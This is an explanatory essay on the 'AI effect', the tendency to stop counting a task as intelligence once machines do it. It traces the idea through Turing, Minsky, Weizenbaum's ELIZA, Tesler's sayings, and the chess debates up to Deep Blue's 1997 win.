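# The AI effect and the changing standard for machine intelligence

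## What the AI effect is

Before 1997, people commonly treated skill at chess as a proxy for the ability to think. That year the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess soon counted for much less in arguments about whether machines can be intelligent.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as needing intelligence, or a system as artificial intelligence (AI), once a machine does the task. Chess is the usual example, but *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Deni Ellis Béchard, *Scientific American*, 2025) treats it as one of a series of cases in which people raised the standard as soon as a machine met it.

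Published definitions of the AI effect differ somewhat on what changes. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes a change of mind about tasks. People assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, describes a change in what people call a technology. They get used to it and no longer consider it AI, and something newer takes its place. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) adds a reason for the change, which is that tasks drop off the list of AI problems when machines solve them without full intelligence. This makes the effect look like a finding about the tasks, while Gonçalves's wording makes it look like a bias.

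### Three changes under one name

In a criterion shift, people stop believing that a task requires intelligence. For example, Kabbach (2025) reports in *Normality and the Turing Test* that intelligence tests stopped including numerical calculation as calculating machines developed.

In a label shift, people stop calling a system or technique AI, or start calling it AI again, even though what it does has not changed. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) gives the example of speech-to-text, which many people once considered AI and may now see as an ordinary tool on their phones.

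Under a rising standard, people judge the same machine output more harshly as they get used to better output. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

These changes often come together, but any of them can happen alone. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) counts chess engines as AI in its opening definition and, a few pages later, describes how chess fell out of use as a test for intelligence. In that case the criterion changed while the label stayed the same. With curve-fitting, the label changed instead. Scientists have used the underlying methods since Newton's time, and Hawley points out that people began to call them AI when machine learning took them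 up, often to profit from the excitement around the word. It seems unlikely that anyone concluded from this that drawing a line through data points takes intelligence. A reader may also find last year's machine translation clumsy but still think that translation takes intelligence and still call the translation program AI.

Of the three, a label shift is the weakest evidence about machines. *AI as IA* (2025) separates two current meanings of "AI": a research program that aims to create agents that can reach goals, and the set of methods the program uses. It adds that since about 2010 the term has been a buzzword that everyone wants to be associated with, and that its meaning has been broadening toward the methods. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a label shift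 is evidence only about fashion and money.

### Renormalization

Renormalization is the process by which people's idea of what is normal shifts to match present conditions, so that they stop noticing a change. Someone who has used a fluent translation program for three years compares its newest version with last month's, not with a world that had no such program, and sees only a small difference. Many small differences can add up to a very large change that nobody noticed. Altman describes progress as a single smooth curve that looks vertical to someone facing forward and flat to someone looking back.

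One way to see the process is to judge today's systems by an earlier standard. A friend of Béchard's suggested taking them back to 1995, when he thought most people would have called them humanlike or better. He may well be right, but that judgment would not necessarily be correct. People in 1995 would not yet have grown used to such systems, but they would also never have seen one fail.

Kabbach argues that renormalization would affect intelligence in particular because "intelligent" in everyday speech mostly means exceptional, and an exceptional performance has to be both good and rare. When a machine lets everyone perform a task well, the performance is still good but no longer rare, and people stop counting it as intelligence. This would explain why correct sums still matter to everyone, although nobody is considered clever for getting them from a calculator. Kabbach extends the argument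 to spelling and encyclopedic knowledge, and he expects large language models (the systems behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of text) to have the same effect on other abilities.

This argument is a problem for the view that the AI effect is a prejudice. If the standard was always "good and rare", then it never changed, and arithmetic simply stopped meeting it. But the account fits some abilities better than others. Ordinary conversation was never rare among people, yet Gonçalves notes that the critics Alan Turing was answering around 1950 viewed command of language as the hallmark of thinking. Rarity cannot explain why conversation should lose that status once machines can converse.

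### The ELIZA effect

People make the opposite mistake, called the ELIZA effect, when they read understanding or feeling into a simple program. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot that mostly rephrased its users' statements as questions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction, which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

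Gonçalves calls the AI effect the conceptual dual of the ELIZA effect. People misjudge what lies behind a machine's behavior in both, crediting it with too much in the ELIZA effect and too little in the AI effect. Learning how a program works is the proper cure for the ELIZA effect, but it can also bring on the AI effect. Someone who learns that a chatbot rearranges sentences is right to stop believing that it cares. It is a mistake, though, to decide that a machine cannot have an ability because its workings can be explained, since every working machine has an explanation of some kind.

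*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from psychology the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs only because she misunderstood the wording of the question. A single success or failure therefore does not settle whether a capacity exists. The paper also discusses what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, which means dismissing a capacity because the machine does not achieve it in a recognizably human way, or holding machines to standards that people would not meet either.

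### Moving a standard and revising it

People who change their criteria for intelligence are often accused of moving the goalposts. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes two ways to interpret such changes. The critical interpretation is that people rig the tests to keep feeling superior. The other is that new tests reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

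Revising the standard for machine intelligence is justified when people drop a criterion because of something they learned about how a machine met it or what the machine still cannot do. The complaint that they are moving the standard is fair when they drop the criterion merely because a machine met it. The two cases can look identical from outside, but three questions help to tell them apart.

A standard for intelligence has moved only if someone said beforehand that the feat would show intelligence. The form of that claim also matters, because "anything that plays chess well is intelligent" is a much stronger claim than "chess takes intelligence in people." The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined the field in terms of tasks that "would require intelligence if done by" humans, a definition Hernández-Orallo quotes, which leaves open what the tasks require of a machine. Chess and arithmetic work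 as proxies for a broader ability because people who are good at them are often good at other things as well. That connection can fail for a machine built to do one thing, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue as a prime example of such narrow ability. Pothos and Widdows similarly explain why people may call a brilliant human calculator intelligent but never a pocket calculator. Intelligence, they argue, implies some generality, and the pocket calculator has none. Anyone who had made only the weaker claim about chess did not need to revise it when Deep Blue won in 1997.

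The claim that "we keep moving the goalposts" may not be true of any individual, because different people may have spoken at different times. By Gonçalves's account, Turing was at first content with chess as a testbed for machine intelligence, but his critics were already dismissing it in 1949 because it was rule-bound. A skeptic who repeated their objection after Deep Blue's victory had not changed position. Hawley makes a related point about the label "AI", which developers, journalists, philosophers and the general public each use differently. Someone who says "that's not really AI, that's just..." may have changed attitude, or may always have reserved the word for something grander. The population also changes as new generations grow up. Hawley quotes the novelist Douglas Adams's rule that whatever exists when you are born is normal and ordinary, and a generation that grew up talking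 to its phones never had an older standard to abandon. In that case the public standard has changed, perhaps with large effects, though no individual has been inconsistent.

When the standard for machine intelligence changes, one can ask whether something learned about the machine justified the change, and whether whoever proposed the new criterion said what would satisfy it. People often justify the change by citing the machine's method, saying that it won by brute force, or sheer quantity of computation. Pothos and Widdows think this reason is weak, because evolution also produced the human brain through something like brute force. They suggest that people are reluctant to call a chess computer intelligent more because it is good at only one thing. What a machine still cannot do is generally a safer reason than its method, since an objection to method can easily become a demand that machines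 think as people do. But an objection to a machine's limits can also go wrong, when the critic picks a limit that most people share.

In the 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions to a theory that predict something new and revisions that only fit known data. When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Astronomers who kept the Earth at the center of the universe also adjusted their theory to fit awkward data, by adding circles upon circles, but their additions predicted nothing new. On this view, a critic of AI who revises a criterion should do as Neptune's discoverers did and commit to an observation that would meet the new criterion.

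The essay argues that a criterion nobody had stated before is not necessarily an excuse, because people may have been relying on it all along. One student in the author's seminar realized, only after thinking about chatbots as friends, that her friendships with people she knew purely online had always assumed they would meet if one of them were nearby. Chatbots came close to qualifying as friends, and the way they fell short revealed this condition.

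Committing to a test is still not quite enough, because a person can publish a precise new test every year and never concede the point the tests were supposed to settle. The essay's model of good practice is a series of benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of tasks for comparing systems) by the researcher François Chollet, each of which clearly defines success. Yet the author expects the next benchmark to be a "probably false" summit as well. People who set a test therefore also have to say what they will concede if a machine passes. This is hardest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because a speaker can slide from one definition to another without noticing.

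### Delegated judgment

This dispute about words may also have practical consequences, because if people stop noticing what machines do once it has become ordinary, they may also stop noticing what machines decide. A delegated judgment is a decision once left to a person's discretion that a machine now makes, or makes unless someone steps in. A bank's fraud filter makes delegated judgments when it blocks card payments, if clerks used to decide which payments to block. So does a system whose recommendation takes effect unless an official overrules it. A calculator does not, because arithmetic was never a matter of discretion.

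Two of the changes described above could keep people from noticing that a decision like the fraud filter's has passed from people to AI. After a label shift, someone listing the decisions that AI makes may leave out the filter because it is "just software", even though fraud detection was a typical example of AI twenty years ago. After renormalization, someone who does list it may not notice the transfer because they have forgotten that a person ever made the decision.

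There is some support for the worry that people rely on AI without noticing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) states that most people use AI daily without always realizing it. Elon University (2018) gathered answers from 979 experts, and a leading theme was that people automatically cede decisions on key aspects of digital life to tools whose workings they never learn. These answers were expert opinion, and they were as much forecast as observation. Klowden and Tao describe a more deliberate "Faustian bargain", in which people give AI growing access to their decision processes to get more done with less tedium, presumably knowing that they are doing so.

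None of this shows that people overlook automated decisions because the programs have been renamed. A decision can go unnoticed because it happens on a company's server, whatever the program is called. The AI label has also been applied more widely since about 2010, which ought to make people notice more systems. The AI effect hides a decision delegated to a machine only if people who would otherwise have noticed the decision overlook it because they have stopped thinking of the machine as intelligent or as AI.

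## First statements of the pattern, 1948 to 1979

The idea behind the AI effect predates the name "artificial intelligence", which researchers adopted in the mid-1950s. The British mathematician Alan Turing ended his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* with a section on "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". Its main claim, quoted by Gonçalves, is that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Turing argued that we have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing if we can explain and predict its behavior, or if it seems to follow no plan. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

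When Turing called intelligence an "emotional" idea, he meant that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on how the observer responds to it, not that the idea is irrational. The word "surprising" works the same way, since a card trick can surprise the audience and bore the magician's assistant without either reaction being mistaken.

Turing compared two people at one moment, whereas the AI effect is a change over time. But the first person can become the second by learning the rules, so his remark implies that a machine should lose credit as people find out how it works. Success alone should not have this effect, because on Turing's account a successful machine that nobody could explain would still look intelligent.

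### The imitation game and its judges

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think. He refused to answer by studying how people use the words, since that would reduce the question to an opinion poll, and proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. The man tries to mislead the questioner about which of them is the woman, and the woman tries to help the questioner. Turing then asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. The modern Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, descends from this version.

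The questioner may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, a player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers, getting a total that is wrong by 100. A player that always added perfectly would be recognizable as a machine.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". If the AI effect were strong, the second prediction would fail even if the first came true, because people would respond to a machine's success by deciding that the game had never tested for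 thinking. Turing may have been trying to bring about the change in usage that he predicted. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda".

Turing specified an "average" questioner, and later added that the judges should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves gives two reasons. Experts are the most likely to explain away a machine's performance, as the 1948 report had suggested. And if ordinary people could no longer tell a machine from a human, public opinion about machines would have changed too, which experts might be too close to notice. Kabbach reads "average" mainly as a statistical term for the combined verdict of many questioners, and Turing does mention using a number of questioners and compiling statistics. The two readings are compatible, but only Gonçalves's explains why Turing later excluded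 experts.

Turing spends much of his 1950 paper replying to objections, and several of his replies describe something close to the AI effect. In one family of objections, the critic accepts everything machines can already do but says that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humor, learning from experience, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one purpose.

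He also noted that people had disbelieved reports of what digital computers could do a few years earlier, if the reports did not explain how the machines were built. Describing how a machine might do X did not impress listeners much either, because they thought that any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

Turing suspected that many of these objections were really about consciousness. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Jefferson stated his standard in advance, but no observation could show that a machine had met it. Turing replied that nobody can check other people's feelings either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks. He also suggested that people object because they like to believe humans are necessarily superior, and he expected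 intellectuals to feel this most strongly because they value thinking most. That is a guess about psychology, and even if it were correct, it would not show that the objections were wrong.

### Minsky on respect and mystery

Marvin Minsky went further and made the observer's ignorance part of the meaning of "intelligence". *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) surveyed the problem-solving techniques that programs then used, such as shortcuts for searching through possibilities and methods for recognizing patterns. Minsky expected researchers to combine such techniques into programs of great ability, but did not expect to find "the seat of intelligence" in any of them. To him, the word seemed to mean little more than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand".

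This makes a performance intelligent only if people respect it and don't understand it. Digestion didn't qualify in 1961 because few people respected it as a performance, though nobody fully understood it. People did respect fast and accurate arithmetic, but they understood how a machine did it. Taken literally, the remark implies that AI research will always look like failure, because researchers have to understand a performance at least roughly to program it, and by then it no longer counts as intelligent.

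Minsky compared this with mathematics, where a theorem seems trivial once one understands its proof, although one may still wonder how anybody found it. Programmers have a similar experience when they look for the clever part of a program. The high-level routines only call low-level ones, which are loops of trivial operations. Minsky said the intelligence vanishes much as a common word loses its meaning when someone repeats it too often.

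Minsky did not conclude that computers cannot think. He wrote that once we understand the structure of the human mind, it may seem less mysterious too, and we may lose some of our self-approval.

### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the same loss of wonder and tried to cause it. His program ELIZA held typed conversations in English. People often call it the first chatbot, although *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out that he meant it as a platform for research on human-machine conversation.

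Weizenbaum (1966) opened *ELIZA* with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that a program dazzles people until somebody explains its workings in plain language. The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and regards the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and remarked that few programs had ever needed it more.

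ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords from a list, which had about fifty entries in the largest version. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", dropped everything before "you", and put the word between them into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other words between them the same way, whatever they meant.

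ELIZA also ranked its keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", so ELIZA could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. The question seems perceptive because Weizenbaum knew that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind, and he wrote the rule accordingly. After using a rule, the program moved on to the next one for that template to avoid repeating itself. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier statement it had stored because it contained "my".

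Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding also came from the setting. Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules made it respond like a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than that he knows nothing about boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and credited it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

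Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves objects that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to pass for a person, while Weizenbaum scripted a simple program to find out whether people would be taken in. Turing did say in a 1951 lecture that teaching a machine so that it had to reach a planned result would be a "gross form of cheating". He was less strict in his 1950 paper, where he suggested that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to confuse the questioner. Weizenbaum's approach proved influential. When an annual prize for chatbots began in Turing's name in the early 1990s, a program called PC Therapist won the first three contests.

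### Whether an explanation counts against intelligence

People who conclude that a machine is not intelligent because we understand how it works are assuming that nothing we understand can be intelligent. Most of them would probably reject that assumption if they saw it written down, because neuroscientists may one day explain human thought too. If that happened tomorrow, we could still prove theorems and comfort our friends, and it would be odd to conclude that we had never been intelligent.

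A critic could reply that human thought will have a different kind of explanation, or that there will never be one. Either may be true. But then it is not enough to point out that a program can be explained, and the critic has to say which kinds of explanation rule out intelligence and why. Being mechanical cannot rule it out if brains turn out to be mechanical as well.

Turing's 1948 view allows a different defense. If intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, then someone who understands a machine and sees no intelligence in it has made no mistake. But someone who does see intelligence in it has made no mistake either. A person, like the machine, would also no longer count as intelligent once we learned to predict their behavior.

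People who know a program's rules also tend to overestimate how well they understand it. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that it is a fallacy to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Arthur Samuel, an AI researcher, denied that machines could think. Minsky replied that a mathematician who chooses a set of axioms does not automatically know every theorem that follows from them, and that a programmer can likewise set up a system whose limits the programmer cannot foresee. Someone who truthfully says "I could have written that" about a program may therefore still be surprised by its results.

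Sometimes, though, the explanation gives a good reason to withdraw credit. A reader of Weizenbaum's rules can predict where ELIZA will fail. If a user says that he is not married and later mentions his wife, the program will not detect the contradiction, because it discards nearly all of its input. Weizenbaum argued that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and ELIZA's rules show that it could not. It seldom had to in its usual role as a therapist, which is why the role suited it.

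In cases like this, the explanation predicts a failure that someone who knew nothing about the program could observe. The failure is then the reason for withdrawing credit, and the explanation only helps people find it. If someone learns how a program works but can't name a task it will fail as a result, the program is just as capable as before, though less mysterious.

Turing seems to have reasoned in this way himself. He allowed that a machine containing a recording of a sonnet being read, and switches to play it at the right moment, would be the sort of "easy contrivance" Jefferson had in mind. To rule this out, he proposed an oral examination, in which the questioner asks why the poet chose a summer's day and whether a winter's day would do as well. A recording would fail at the first unexpected question. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it gave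 good answers throughout.

Weizenbaum's paper contains both kinds of reasoning. By its opening maxim, every program belongs among the curios once somebody has explained it. But he also planned a better ELIZA that would build up a picture of its user and infer that an unmarried man who speaks of his wife may be a widower or divorced. By his own test of understanding, such a program would deserve some credit, however well its author had explained it. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) argued that how much understanding a conversation requires depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines can understand anything absolutely. That position is hard to reconcile with dismissing a program just because someone has explained it.

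The argument from explanation hardly applies to some machines. Turing wanted his game to be open to a machine that worked even though its builders, using largely experimental methods, could not satisfactorily describe how. Large language models come close to that description. A critic who calls them "just statistics" may understand how engineers train them, but that is far from knowing what the trained system will do.

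### Tesler, Hofstadter and McCorduck

The best-known summary of the AI effect is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and called it Tesler's Theorem.

Tesler gives a different wording in *CV*, a page on his website. He writes that in about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

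The two versions describe different changes. Tesler mocks people who revise their idea of intelligence to reserve it for humans, and his mention of animals shows that he was not thinking only of computers. Hofstadter's version reads more like a definition of a research field. It could be true even if nobody's idea of intelligence changed, because AI researchers could leave each solved problem to others and start on the next.

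Tesler is the best source for what he said, but he was writing decades later, and Hofstadter's wording appeared in print first. Tesler also describes a different motive from the one that Turing, in 1948, and Minsky had described. They thought people stopped crediting a machine with intelligence once they understood it. In Tesler's account, people would withdraw credit even from a machine they did not understand, if it had done something they wanted to reserve for humans.

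Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, published *Machines Who Think* in the same year as Hofstadter's book. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said "but that's not thinking". The critics may have been different people each time. In the 2004 edition she described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed AI's successful programs, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Her remark about the critics describes a criterion shift. The paradox is a label shift, which would make AI look like a field of failures even if everyone judged each program fairly.

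### Where the famous sayings come from

Many later writers quote one-line versions of the AI effect as if the founders of the field had coined them. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations, looked for the earliest record of each. His message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), gives a dated list from 1971 to 2017.

| Saying | Credited to | Earliest record on O'Toole's list |
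|---|---|---|
| AI is the collective name for problems we cannot yet solve properly by computer (paraphrase) | Bertram Raphael | 1971, reported by Donald Michie |
| "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler | 1979, reported by Hofstadter |
| "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Nobody | 1982 |
| "If it works, it isn't AI" | Edward Feigenbaum | 1984, anonymous; Feigenbaum's name appears in 1988 |
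| "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy | 2011, reported by Bertrand Meyer |
| "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Larry Tesler | 2017, reported by Garry Kasparov |

The McCarthy quotation is the most doubtful. McCarthy named the field, so the remark would have some authority if he had made it. O'Toole found no record of it before October 2011, the month McCarthy died. Three well-known books on AI, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, credit him with it, but all three rely on the same 2012 article. McCarthy may still have said it, since people often repeat a remark for years before anyone prints it. Feigenbaum's case looks similar on a smaller scale, because the saying was in print without an author four years before it was credited to him.

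The sentiment is certainly old. The list has nine versions from 1982 to 1985, several of them anonymous. In some, the cause is understanding how the machine works, as it was for Turing and Minsky. In others it is the machine's usefulness, which is closer to McCorduck's paradox. Most of those with known authors come from people who worked on computers and AI, who had an interest in complaining that their successes earned no credit. The sayings are good evidence of what researchers felt, but weak evidence of whether the public had changed its mind.

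O'Toole also gives the example of early AI researchers who worked on programs that could factor polynomials and do calculus. They made so much progress that the work stopped counting as AI and became part of the study of algorithms. The label could change without anyone deciding whether calculus takes intelligence.

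## Chess and Go, 1950 to 2017

In both chess and Go, researchers wrote down what they expected long before a machine beat the best human players, so readers can compare what people said before and after each victory.

### Claims made before Deep Blue

Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, worked out how a computer could play chess before any computer had played a game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave practical reasons for starting with chess, such as its exact rules and clear goal. He also noted that people generally think skillful play requires "thinking", so a program that played well would force us either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

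The second option is a criterion shift, which Shannon described 47 years before Kasparov's defeat. He presented it as one of two possible responses and did not call it a mistake. His program only had to play about as well as a good human player. Programs could beat most people well before 1997, so by his standard, people faced this choice years before Deep Blue won.

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk at length. They also expected that, in the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

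The chess forecast was thirty years too early. In the same talk, Simon and Newell announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", so they did not treat the championship as a test of whether machines can think. Their evidence for such machines was a few early programs, including one of their own that searched for proofs of theorems. In the 1998 email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was presumably judging the direction of progress rather than the dates.

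Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, was a prominent skeptic. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he said in his 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do* that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. This is the magazine's paraphrase, and Dreyfus may have been less blunt. If the paraphrase is fair, the 1997 match proved him wrong about what machines could do. It would not show that he had changed his standard for machine intelligence, because he could predict that machines would never win at chess without believing that a win would prove them intelligent.

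Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest early statement that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best human chess players. In 1979 he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. Programs that good "will not be exclusively chess programs", he wrote, but "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would prefer to discuss poetry. He labeled this a speculation. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

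### How Deep Blue chose a move

Shannon showed that it is impractical to play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that checked a million of these games every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

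Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating how good each resulting position is. The formula that makes the estimate is called an evaluation function. In his rough example, each side has a total of

200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M,

where K, Q, R, B, N and P count that side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, D, S and I count three kinds of badly placed pawn, and M counts its legal moves. The position's score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook while Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, and everything else is equal, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, which slightly favors White.

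The computer then assumes that each player will choose their best move. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to positions scored +1, −7 and −6. White should choose the first of the three, because it guarantees the highest score. To look further ahead, the computer works backward through the possible moves, taking the lowest score wherever it is Black's turn and the highest wherever it is White's.

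The computer can also skip many of the replies. If one possible move for White guarantees a score of +1, and the computer finds a reply to another that leads to −7, it can reject that other move without checking the rest of Black's replies. AI researchers developed this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, in the 1950s.

IBM's Deep Blue combined these ideas with fast custom chips. For the first few moves, it looked up a reply in its opening book, a large store of moves from earlier games and analyses. After that it searched, following some lines of play much further than others. It used an evaluation function to score the positions it reached. The function's weights depended on the kind of position, so a bishop could count for more with one arrangement of pawns than another. Deep Blue then worked backward from the scores to choose a move.

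Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996, losing one game. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½ to 2½ in May 1997.

The usual explanation for Deep Blue's win is brute force, and its search speed makes that plausible. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the chess grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put that speed at 200 million positions a second. In a separate essay in the same work, Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave a figure of 18 billion positions in an average three-minute turn, or 100 million a second. In an experiment that Shannon described, a chess master considered 44 positions when choosing a move.

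But Simon and Munakata thought that speed explained little of the improvement between the two matches. The computer had become twice as fast, but it still had to follow an average of four or five moves at each turn, even after pruning, so the added speed extended its search by less than half of one player's move (log 2 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 0.46). Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched noticed a different quality of play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the gain came from better chess knowledge in the opening book and the evaluation function.

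Their argument is good, but they partly inferred the program's design from its play and from statements by members of the IBM team. Simon had also argued since the 1950s that knowledge could take the place of exhaustive search, so the conclusion supported his existing view. Even if they were right, Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of times as many positions as the chess master, and people had programmed in its knowledge.

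### Reactions to the two matches

Kasparov changed his mind about Deep Blue. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time, he wrote that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" on February 10, 1996, when Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", the kind he had thought a computer would never make. In 2010, he wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

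Kasparov had lost the rematch by then, which gave him a motive to think less of Deep Blue. But he had also had fourteen years to learn how chess programs work, which may have justified his lower opinion. The alarm clock is a poor comparison in one respect, because its owner knows when it will ring, whereas Deep Blue's programmers could not have picked its moves themselves. Shannon had pointed out that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate its next move, but that the program might well play better than the designer if both had the same amount of time.

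John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, was disappointed by how the program won. In *AI as Sport* (*Science*, 1997), he cited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

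Early chess programs ignored unpromising moves, as people do, and one Soviet program rejected a move if a similar move had already failed in a similar position. McCarthy complained that programmers later dropped these methods because computers had become fast enough to manage without them. Human players also divide the board into regions and analyze each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of the time could not have searched far enough ahead. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computation, so that programmers would have to find better methods.

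After a machine had won, McCarthy still thought that chess could teach researchers about intelligence, and he called for it to become a *Drosophila* again. He objected that the programmers had reached the target without learning much about the methods people use on harder problems.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, admitted that the win had surprised him. After the 1996 match he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

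He rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue only searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. Suppose a grandmaster succeeds mainly by comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. People call this insight because the right comparison just occurs to him. If a computer did the same, we could watch it check the 10,000 positions one by one, and the insight would seem to disappear.

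McDermott compared people who deny that Deep Blue really thinks about chess to someone who denies that an airplane flies because it "doesn't flap its wings". A contributor to the 1997 Humanist mailing-list discussion *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* made the same comparison with the Wright brothers' airplane. The analogy is a good answer to people who object only to the machine's method. It does not settle whether Deep Blue thought, because people can see whether an airplane is flying but disagree about what would show that a machine is thinking. McDermott himself suggested that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent and knew a great deal about something very narrow.

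Monroe Newborn, who developed one of the early chess programs, argued that programs like Deep Blue are "thinking" when they play, according to Stanford University's notice of a 1997 symposium.

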